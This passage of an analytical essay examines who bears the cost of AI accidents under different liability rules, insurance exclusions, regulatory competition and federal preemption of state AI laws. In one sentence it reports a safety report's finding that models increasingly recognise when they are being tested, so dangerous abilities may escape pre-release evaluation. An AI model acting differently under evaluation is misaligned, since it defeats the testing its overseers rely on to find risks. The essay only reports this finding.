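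The insurer bears that loss only until the next renewal, when it charges $8,000 or stops covering AI, and the cost moves to policyholders and their customers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how this happened in cyber insurance in 2019 and 2020, when an unexpected wave of ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple many premiums. General liability insurers can stay exposed for longer, because they usually cover any injury that happened during the policy year, even if the victim sues years later. Some specialist AI policies instead cover only claims made while the policy is in force.

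In other cases the insurer only moves money between policyholders. If it sold equal numbers of the policies in both jurisdictions at a single price of $5,200, each shop in the negligence jurisdiction would pay $2,800 towards the cost of a shop in the strict one, and the insurer would lose nothing. That couldn't last long, because a competitor could offer shops in the negligence jurisdiction $2,400 and leave the original insurer with the shops that cost more to insure. Econofact suggests that new AI policies could shift more of the cost of AI accidents onto the insurers willing to sell them, but this will happen only where insurers charge too little.

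### Fines that insurers may not pay

A fine deters less if somebody else pays it. For this reason, Britain's financial regulator forbids the firms it supervises from insuring against its fines, and California and New York don't let insurers pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Elsewhere the law is often unclear, and many policies promise to cover fines only "where insurable by law". According to *The coverage gap*, the insurer QBE sells an endorsement (an addition to a standard policy) that covers fines under the EU's AI Act if the policyholder can show that it followed the Act's governance framework. Even then, whether QBE may pay could depend on which country's law governs the policy.

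A ban on insuring fines moves the cost from the whole industry's customers to the owners of the firm that broke the rule. Suppose 100 developers each have a 1 per cent chance of a €10 million fine in a given year. If they can insure against it, each pays €100,000 plus the insurer's expenses. Because they all pay this regularly, they can probably pass much of it on to customers. If the law forbids insurance, one developer pays €10 million in a typical year and the other 99 pay nothing. The fined developer can't easily raise its prices, because its competitors don't have the same cost, so its shareholders bear nearly all of the fine.

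A ban on insuring fines can also hurt victims. A small developer that pays a fine out of its own assets has less left to compensate the people it injured, and the fine goes to the state. Companies can also avoid a ban by buying cover abroad. Insurers in Bermuda have long covered American companies for punitive damages where insurers at home are barred from paying them.

### Silent cover

Most businesses that use AI rely on insurance policies that don't mention it. Insurers call this silent cover, and the broker Aon estimates that it makes up more than 90 per cent of the AI risk they insure, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. For RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Romanosky and Robinson examined policy documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Hinton divides insurers into those that exclude AI, those that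 expressly cover it, and the largest group, which does neither. RAND identified the silent group by elimination, so its size is approximate.

A policy that is silent on AI may well pay, but the policyholder can't be sure until a claim arrives. Meta learned this in February 2026, when a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of its insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Silent policies are already less common in professional liability, where insurers moved towards explicit terms or exclusions during 2025, according to research by the broker Willis cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

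### The exclusions

The company Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms appear in more than 80 per cent of American property and casualty policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add any of three ISO exclusions for generative AI, which the National Law Review describes:

- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims.
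- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

The CG 40 47 exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and another National Law Review article explains that AI may not have to be the only cause. W.R. Berkley's own exclusion is broader because it applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could refuse a claim because the victim's lawyer had mentioned AI in the complaint.

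A victim who wants the insurer's money therefore has a reason to leave AI out of the claim. That may be possible under negligence, because the lawyer can argue that a shop gave careless advice and not mention how the shop produced it. Under a strict liability law for defective software, the victim has to prove that the software was defective, which triggers the exclusion. The strict liability law is more generous on paper, but it could leave the victim with a defendant who has no insurance for the claim.

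It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover for AI, because the available figures count requests and approvals rather than exclusions in use. AIG, Berkley and Great American all asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and more than 60 insurers had done so by September 2026. Regulators approved over 80 per cent of the requests, by The Information's count. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites 2,369 exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. However, AIG says it adopts ISO's forms automatically and has no plans to use the AI exclusion form. RAND has no data on how many insurers have applied the exclusions, and Bloomberg Law still described their rollout as limited in November.

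CSIS calls this a retreat. It reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and 8 types of insurance from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. That count makes coverage look scarcer than it is, because a business needs only one of its policies to pay for a given loss, and some exclusions are normal, such as an employment policy not covering a patent dispute. CSIS's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, developed one of the remedies that CSIS recommends. The insurance scholars Abraham and Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, expect the worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. The evidence so far favors their view, though that could change over the next few policy renewals.

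Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is trying to stop the exclusions from spreading. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, warned the same month of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh has a financial interest in opposing exclusions because it makes its money by arranging cover, but it also places enough business for insurers to take its threat seriously.

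A few insurers explicitly cover AI. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers the same limit, and Armilla offers up to $25 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. In the earlier example of an event that costs bystanders $4 billion, a $50 million policy would pay 1.25 per cent of the loss and OpenAI's cover would pay 7.5 per cent. Limits stay low partly because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Some policies are also narrow. AXA XL's endorsement covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that only use a service like ChatGPT.

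### What an exclusion does to a business, its customer and a neighbour

Munich Re's subsidiary HSB gives the example of a chatbot whose installation instructions cause water damage. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer how to connect a washing machine, and the flood does $100,000 of damage to the customer's flat and $100,000 to the neighbour's below. The shop has assets of $120,000. Under strict liability, the shop accepts that it must pay. Under negligence, the case goes to trial and the defence costs $40,000. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, who bears the cost with ordinary cover and with CG 40 47 attached. It leaves out premiums and the victims' legal fees.

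| Rule | AI cover | Insurer | Shop | Customer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict liability | Excluded | 0 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Negligence, shop careless | Yes | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence, shop careless | Excluded | 0 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Negligence, shop careful | Yes | 40 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Negligence, shop careful | Excluded | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

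The exclusion bankrupts the shop under strict liability, and also under negligence if the shop was careless. Its victims lose more under negligence because the shop spends a third of its assets on lawyers before it pays them. If the shop was careful, its victims get nothing under negligence, with or without the exclusion. The exclusion still costs the shop $40,000 in legal fees, since a liability insurer normally pays for the defence even when the claim fails. A careful business therefore needs the cover even in a lenient jurisdiction.

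The shop might try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the model. OpenAI's standard business terms, like other developers', limit liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. If the shop paid $6,000 in that period, it can recover at most $6,000. The neighbour signed no such contract and could sue the developer directly if the court treats the model as a product. More likely, the neighbour claims on home insurance. The home insurer, which also never priced AI risk, then pays the neighbour's $40,000, $60,000 or $100,000, and other households eventually bear the cost through their premiums.

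### Does AI insurance cost more where the law is stricter?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what the same AI cover costs in different jurisdictions, partly because of how insurers sell it. Ordinary American insurers file their policy wording, and often their prices, with state regulators, but specialist insurers mostly don't have to. RAND found no standalone AI policy in the filings it examined.

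The indirect evidence is thin. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests to exclude AI, though perhaps only because more insurers applied there. Filings in 49 states, including many with no AI safety law, suggest that insurers are reacting to the technology and to lawsuits in general rather than to particular statutes. In a Geneva Association survey of six countries, businesses in the United States and China wanted AI cover most, and those in Japan, Germany and France were more cautious. These differences match how much businesses in each country use AI, but they do not show what those businesses pay.

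The availability of AI insurance differs between countries, mostly because of governments' policies on insurance rather than their liability rules. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies named AI a priority for specialised insurance, backed by risk reserves, while American regulators were approving AI exclusions. A Chinese firm might find cover more easily than an American one even if both faced the same liability.

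The pricing example above is therefore a prediction. It will probably come true first for large, separately negotiated policies, where an underwriter has time to ask which countries the policyholder's customers live in. Insurers may not ask small businesses this question.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurers have a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers to regulators, because insurers judge which precautions are worthwhile and monitor their policyholders. They also compare insurers to courts, because insurers decide claims. Trout agrees that insurers sometimes reduce harm but asks when that reduction outweighs moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays.

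Suppose a precaution costing a developer $400,000 a year would cut the annual chance of a $100 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Society would save $1 million a year on average. An uninsured developer with $10 million in assets would save only $100,000, because it can't lose more than it owns, so it wouldn't take the precaution. An insurer with a $100 million limit would save the full $1 million and could offer a discount that more than paid for the precaution. With a $25 million limit, the insurer would save $250,000. Adding the developer's own $100,000 brings the total saving to $350,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer still wouldn't take it.

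All this assumes that the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has no basis for a discount, and a fully insured developer saves nothing by being careful.

Trout concludes that insurers can do the most about catastrophic accidents that harm third parties, who can't protect themselves by refusing to buy, as customers can. Insurers might also correct problems in frontier AI such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. Trout thinks the best arrangement is a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that covers a few large developers for catastrophes. Developers then couldn't get easier terms by threatening to switch to a more lenient competitor. Trout doesn't expect this to happen unless governments make the insurance compulsory, and would not let developers meet the requirement with a pure captive,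 a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive pays claims with its parent's money, so no outsider has a financial stake in checking the parent's work.

Cyber insurance is the obvious test, and people disagree about its record. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites it as a case where nervous insurers helped make a technology safer. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers did little to reduce policyholders' risk. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and competition discouraged anything more intrusive. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, which gave companies little reason to spend more on security. Insurers also couldn't learn much from their own claims, because the lawyers they hired sometimes kept the details of an attack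 off the record in case of a lawsuit.

Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case because they explain step by step why the discounts never rewarded good security. Their account is compatible with Trout's because cyber insurers competed for many different kinds of customers, whereas Trout proposes one insurer for a handful of similar ones. But under Trout's proposal there would still be no agreement about which precautions make an AI system safe, so the insurer wouldn't know which ones to require.

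Some AI insurers already set conditions. AIUC requires certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* notes that other insurers make customers disclose how they manage AI before a policy will pay. The investor David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers might refuse to protect a company's directors after a safety problem that the company had reported internally. That could make directors more careful or staff less willing to report problems.

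*The coverage gap* argues that a Swiss company with American insurance and a German one insured at Lloyd's of London face the same exclusion if their insurers adopt the same wording. Such conditions can spread across borders in the same way, but an insurer has reason to prevent an accident only where it would have to pay for it. If a developer is liable in Germany but not in a country with laxer rules, its insurer will ask for precautions that reduce German claims. As with the Brussels effect, safer training of the model would protect people in both countries, while extra human checks on answers to German users would protect only Germans.

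Insurance can be a powerful constraint when businesses can't operate without it, as in shipping. Nearly every major port requires ships to have liability cover, so when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's oil exports fell sharply. None of the AI laws compared earlier requires a developer to have insurance before it sells a product, so a developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can go without cover or set up a captive insurer. Its business customers might object, since many companies refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, but users of a free chatbot are unlikely to ask whether its developer is insured.

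## Does total harm stay the same when the payer changes?

In the example of the lax and strict jurisdictions, expected harm was $10 million a year in both, and only the payer differed. But if an insurer's discount persuades a developer to take more care, the strict jurisdiction would have fewer accidents. The size of that difference determines whether regulatory divergence is mostly a dispute about money or also one about how many people get hurt.

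*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes the best case for the assumption that total harm stays the same. In its example, a rancher's cattle stray on to the farm next door and eat the crops. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, and a ton sells for $1. If the rancher is liable, the third steer adds $3 to the damages, so the rancher keeps it only if it earns more than that. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd is the same size, the cattle eat the same crops, and the liability rule changes only how much money each neighbour ends up with.

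The same reasoning works for some AI products. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that prevents $3 million in losses to its business customers. If the developer is liable, it installs the safeguard to avoid paying damages. If it isn't liable, the customers can pay it between $1 million and $3 million to install the safeguard, and both sides gain. If the safeguard cost $4 million, nobody would install it under either rule.

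This result, the Coase theorem, depends on bargaining that costs nothing. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* points out that Coase called that assumption unrealistic. The parties also need to know their legal rights before they can trade them. Where courts haven't decided whether an AI model is a product, neither side knows who should pay whom.

### Strangers can't bargain

Suppose a developer could stop $5 million of fraud a year with a filter that costs $2 million. The fraud has 10 million potential victims, each with an expected loss of 50 cents. To buy the filter, they would have to find one another, agree on contributions and negotiate with the developer, and each would do better by letting the others pay. Saving 50 cents isn't worth that effort, so if the developer isn't liable, the fraud continues. If the law shifts the losses to the developer by making it liable, and victims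 can collect, the developer installs the filter and prevents the $5 million of harm.

A bank that refunds its defrauded customers might have enough at stake to negotiate for them. But most bystanders have no one to do this, and many won't know that an AI product was involved even after it has hurt them.

### Users can't judge safety

Customers at least deal with the seller, so the price could reflect the risk without separate bargaining. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that this works only if customers know how risky each seller is. If they know only the average risk, a careful seller can't charge more than a careless one. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, a restaurant that pays for a cleaner kitchen loses business to cheaper ones if diners can't tell the difference.

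Suppose two chatbots do the same job. The riskier one causes each user $8 a year in expected losses, and the safer one causes $2 but costs $3 more to provide. Users who know this buy the safer one and save $3 overall. Users who don't know it buy the cheaper one and bear the $8 in expected losses. If developers have to compensate users, the riskier chatbot's price rises by $8 and the safer one's by only $2. The safer chatbot is then cheaper, so users can choose it on price without knowing anything about its safety.

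Like diners, most AI users can't easily check the risk themselves. Large companies can test a model before they buy it, but even specialists find testing difficult. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Making developers liable should therefore reduce harm to ordinary consumers more than harm to large corporate customers, who can check some of the risk and negotiate over it.

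### Liability changes how much people use a product

Even if every developer takes the right precautions, who pays still affects the number of accidents because it changes how much people use the product. Under negligence, a careful seller doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so the price leaves out their cost and people buy too much. Under strict liability, the price includes that cost. Shavell compares this to taxis. If careful drivers don't pay when they hit pedestrians, fares are too low and people take too many rides.

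In the earlier monopoly example, (100 − *p*) thousand people subscribed at an annual price of *p* dollars. Suppose instead that several developers compete and charge what a subscription costs them, $20, and that each subscription does $5 a year of harm to bystanders despite all reasonable care. Under negligence, 80,000 people subscribe and the harm is $400,000. Under strict liability, the price is $25, 5,000 people cancel, and harm falls to $375,000. Those 5,000 people valued the subscription at less than $25, its combined cost to the developer and bystanders.

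That is a drop of only 6 per cent, although it would be larger if users were more sensitive to price. If the subscribers were the victims and knew the risk, usage wouldn't change, because the full price would be the same under either rule.

Strict liability can also increase some kinds of harm. A firm that expects full compensation for a chatbot's mistakes may use the chatbot for work that a person ought to do. Courts can refuse to compensate users who were careless, but they can't easily judge whether a firm relied on it too often. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm leads both the seller and the victim to choose the right amount of use, since each would have to bear the whole loss to do so.

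### Developers and deployers

Coase's conditions come closest to holding between a developer and the businesses that build on its model. They already have a contract, and they know more about the risk than the public does. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a theoretical paper by Nikita Tsoy, gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Suppose such mistakes cost one agency $100,000 a year and a new law moves $60,000 of that to the model's developer. In Tsoy's model, the developer raises its fee by $60,000 and both companies spend as much on safety as before, so total harm stays the same.

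Making the companies liable for harm that neither paid for before does change their behaviour. They gain more from preventing accidents, but the product becomes less profitable, so they sell less of it and have less reason to invest in it. Safety spending rises if extra training could prevent most of the accidents they now pay for, but it can fall if most of those accidents would happen anyway.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one developer and one specialist that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. The two companies first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make its model, and the specialist can make it safer. Each extra unit of safety brings in the same extra revenue, but each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

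In the paper's simplest numerical case, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the companies split the revenue evenly, each contributes 0.25. When a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already does, the developer can contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must do all the work or give up the product. The specialist complies, and safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls from the same level to almost zero. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38, nearly a quarter below the unregulated level. With a minimum of 0.37, the developer would no longer gain from cutting its contribution, and safety would stay at 0.5.

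Regulating both companies avoids this. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. A private agreement wouldn't achieve this, because each company would save money by doing less than it had agreed. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum safety standard below the existing safety level has no effect, and a higher one increases safety unless it drives companies out of the market. The two papers differ in several assumptions.

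| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | One developer and, in the main proofs, one specialist | One developer and at least two competing businesses |
| When they agree on payment | Before either invests in safety | After the developer invests, before the businesses do |
| Benefit of more safety | The same for each extra unit | Smaller for each extra unit |
| Cost of more safety | Rises faster with each extra unit | The same for each extra unit of training data |
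| If the developer does less | The specialist adds only its usual amount, unless a rule demands more | The businesses make up the shortfall, if they were already investing |
| Minimum below the existing level | Can lower safety | No effect |

Tsoy attributes the difference partly to Laufer and colleagues leaving out competition and bargaining. That seems only partly right, because Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining over revenue shares, and in Tsoy's equations a business's safety spending doesn't depend on what its rivals spend. What happens when the developer does less probably matters more. In Tsoy's model, businesses restore safety to a fixed target on their own, so a minimum below that target never affects them. The specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model has no such target, and the minimum forces it to do work that the developer used to do.

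Neither paper tests its assumptions on real companies, and Tsoy's excludes catastrophes. The assumption that businesses have a fixed target seems plausible for a chatbot's legal advice, which a travel agency can correct with its own data, but less plausible for flaws that only the developer can find. A country with no big developers of its own might find it easiest to regulate local deployers lightly and leave foreign developers alone, but this kind of rule backfires in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

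### Do jurisdictions compete by lowering their standards?

So far the rules have been fixed and companies have responded to them. Governments respond to one another too. If they compete for AI companies by weakening their rules, divergence could increase total harm everywhere. The argument needs three premises:

1. Developers can move, or can serve a country's customers from somewhere else.
2. Governments want the jobs, taxes and strategic advantage that developers bring.
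3. Much of the harm falls on people in other countries.

Suppose a rule would cost a developer $15 million a year and prevent $40 million of harm. Of that harm, 10 per cent would have fallen on the developer's home country. The developer is worth $50 million a year to that country, and there is a one in five chance that the rule would drive it away. The home government compares $4 million of harm prevented with an expected loss of $10 million, and rejects the rule. The world loses a net benefit of $25 million. Every other country that might host the developer faces the same calculation.

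Governments talk as if the second premise were true. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples, including Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

Abiri objects that the advantage doesn't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is a good reply to a government that wants a permanent lead, but not to one that wants jobs. Abiri also cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The effects may differ for AI, since a software company is easier to move than a steelworks, though its data centres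 are not.

Recent evidence on whether jurisdictions weaken AI safety rules to keep developers is mixed. The EU postponed its high-risk duties and Colorado repealed its AI Act, but late technical standards help explain the EU's delay, and federal pressure helps explain Colorado's repeal. California was the first state to pass a frontier safety law, even though it has the most to lose if frontier developers leave. Developers also don't always follow through on threats to leave. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict, but OpenAI still operates there.

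A rule on products sold in a country still applies if the developer moves abroad, so the developer gains little by moving unless it also gives up those customers. The first premise is much stronger for rules on how a company trains a model or uses it internally, which usually only the host government can enforce. If standards do fall, those rules will probably weaken first.

### Evidence from races between companies

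Some of the pressure on governments comes from races between companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that choose how much computing power to use to make their AI systems more capable. A catastrophe caused by any one of them would ruin all three, but each considers only its own loss, and arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does, and the risk falls much less than under the common limit.

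A country that restrained only its own developers would probably face the same problem. But these numbers aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the competition to make the developers race at that speed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people recruited online played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the winner received a prize of 100. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe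 choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The value of playing Safe depended heavily on what the rival chose. In a nine-round race, a player who always chose Safe would earn 59 if the rival also always chose Safe, but 5.4 if the rival always chose Unsafe.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. With the race unchanged, they found no significant difference. The players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. This matters for liability because a setback works rather like damages, as a loss the company bears for its own recklessness.

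The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. The title "Falling behind" therefore claims more than the data support. Every group was in a race, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without one. The setbacks also hurt only the player, whereas a real accident would hurt strangers too.

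This is modest evidence that companies copy a rival's recklessness. It is very indirect evidence about governments, because a legislature doesn't choose between two options every minute and its voters may be among the victims.

### Why strict rules may spread instead

Several forces push standards up, including the Brussels effect and a jurisdiction's temptation to be generous to local victims at foreign companies' expense. New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws much like California's rather than weaker ones. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary but that a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some of it law. With so few binding rules to weaken, a general race to the bottom would be hard to detect yet. Still, the frontier laws are not what one would expect if it were the main force.

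### When "about the same harm" is a fair approximation

The assumption that total harm stays the same is a good approximation when a law only moves liability between a developer and a business customer who can negotiate and understands the risk. It is also reasonable when prices change only slightly, because most people will keep using the product. It is a poor approximation when the victims are strangers, or consumers who can't compare products, and the developer could prevent many of the accidents cheaply.

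Comparing two jurisdictions in the same year also gives a different answer from comparing one jurisdiction before and after it changes its law. In the original example, each jurisdiction had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that would cost bystanders $4 billion. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve that chance wherever the developer used it. In the strict jurisdiction, the safeguard would save the developer $2 million a year in expected damages, so the developer would have good reason to adopt it if it or its insurer could pay such a claim.

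| Expected harm ($ million a year) | Lax jurisdiction | Strict jurisdiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second jurisdiction becomes strict | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Safeguard used only in the strict jurisdiction | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Safeguard built into the model sold in both | 8 | 8 | 16 |

In the last row, the strict jurisdiction's law prevents $4 million of harm a year, half of it in the lax jurisdiction. Because harm is equal in the two jurisdictions, somebody comparing them might wrongly conclude that liability affects only who pays. If the strict jurisdiction repealed its law, harm would rise equally in both, and the comparison would still show no difference.

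## Ways to align the rules, and who pays under each

Governments that align their rules can remove duplication, differences in strictness, or cost export. Duplication means that a developer has to prove the same thing to two regulators. Strictness differs when one jurisdiction demands much more precaution or compensation than another. Cost export means that outsiders help pay for a jurisdiction's generous compensation to victims. Companies asking for uniform rules talk mostly about duplication, but many of the proposals they support would also change how strict the rules are, and therefore who bears the harm.

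### Does one rule cost everyone less?

Suppose a developer sells in two states. The strict state requires a safety programme that costs $3 million a year and cuts expected harm there from $10 million to $6 million. The lax state requires one that costs $1 million and cuts expected harm from $10 million to $9 million. Separate audits and forms add $1 million. Neither state makes the developer pay damages, so the public bears the harm.

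| $ million a year | Developer's compliance | Harm to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different rules, separate paperwork | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Different rules, shared paperwork | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Lax rule in both states | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Strict rule in both states | 6 | 12 | 18 |

With the lax rule in both states, the developer saves 60 per cent of its compliance costs, but the total doesn't change because people in the strict state suffer $3 million more harm. Only $1 million of the developer's saving comes from ending duplication, and shared paperwork would save the same amount without hurting anyone. The strict rule in both states gives the lowest total, but the developer pays more than it did under the patchwork.

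The strict rule is the cheapest here because we assumed that the strict programme works well. If it cut harm only to $8.5 million, the lax rule would be the cheapest of the four. Users would probably notice little either way, because these costs are mostly fixed and so have little effect on prices.

The industry's best-known figure is much larger. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. So 94 per cent of the estimate is a growth forecast based on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers only the federal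 budget, so it leaves out the losses of people the state laws would have protected.

The case for uniformity is stronger where laws contradict each other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. Companies cannot resolve that conflict by spending more. The state laws on frontier models, by contrast, mostly differ only in degree.

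### A common minimum

A common minimum, or floor, sets the least that every jurisdiction must require and lets each one add more. This removes the laxest rules. People in places without a rule gain protection, and developers pay for more precaution there. Duplication remains because strict jurisdictions can add their own audits and forms.

American law on car emissions limits that problem. When the federal government lets California set a stricter standard, other states can copy it or keep the federal one, but they can't write a third, so manufacturers face at most two. The arrangement depends on federal permission, though, and in 2025 Congress cancelled several of California's permissions.

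States can also build something like a floor by copying one another's laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws become the national standard before Congress acts. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the negotiations over Illinois's law. Developers have a reason to favor copies of a law they helped negotiate, and matching laws do save them money.

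Copying another jurisdiction's rules works only where the legislature agrees to it. Utah's House Bill 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

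### Preemption, and what replaces the state law

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, ends duplication between states on the issues it covers. Its effect on the public depends almost entirely on what Congress puts in place of the state laws.

A provision in the US budget bill of summer 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal safety rules in return. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection that still left the pressure to centralise in place.

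President Trump tried another approach in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*, the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose some federal broadband money. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its own law already overrides state laws.

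An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this argument in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), and Florida's Republican governor said much the same. Mondaq (2026) found that by March 2026 the agencies had missed most of their deadlines and the task force hadn't sued anyone.

The order still had some effect. The Justice Department and xAI later challenged Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it before any court ruled on their suits. In July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A state that expects years of litigation may weaken its law even if it would have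 won, and its residents then suffer any harm the stronger law would have prevented.

The White House went further in March 2026 with a framework that asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would also bar states from penalising developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. If that bar extended to private lawsuits, a pensioner cheated by a fraudster using a chatbot could sue only the fraudster. Developers and their insurers would gain at the expense of people harmed by such misuse.

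For medical products, who pays for an injury can depend on one clause in a statute. Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst in his artery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device blocked his claims under state law, because the statute on devices contains a preemption clause. He bore his own loss. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let Diana Levine keep an award of more than $6 million from a drug's manufacturer for an injury that led to the loss of her arm. The same federal agency had approved the drug's label, but the statute on drugs has no such clause.

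### The Great American AI Act

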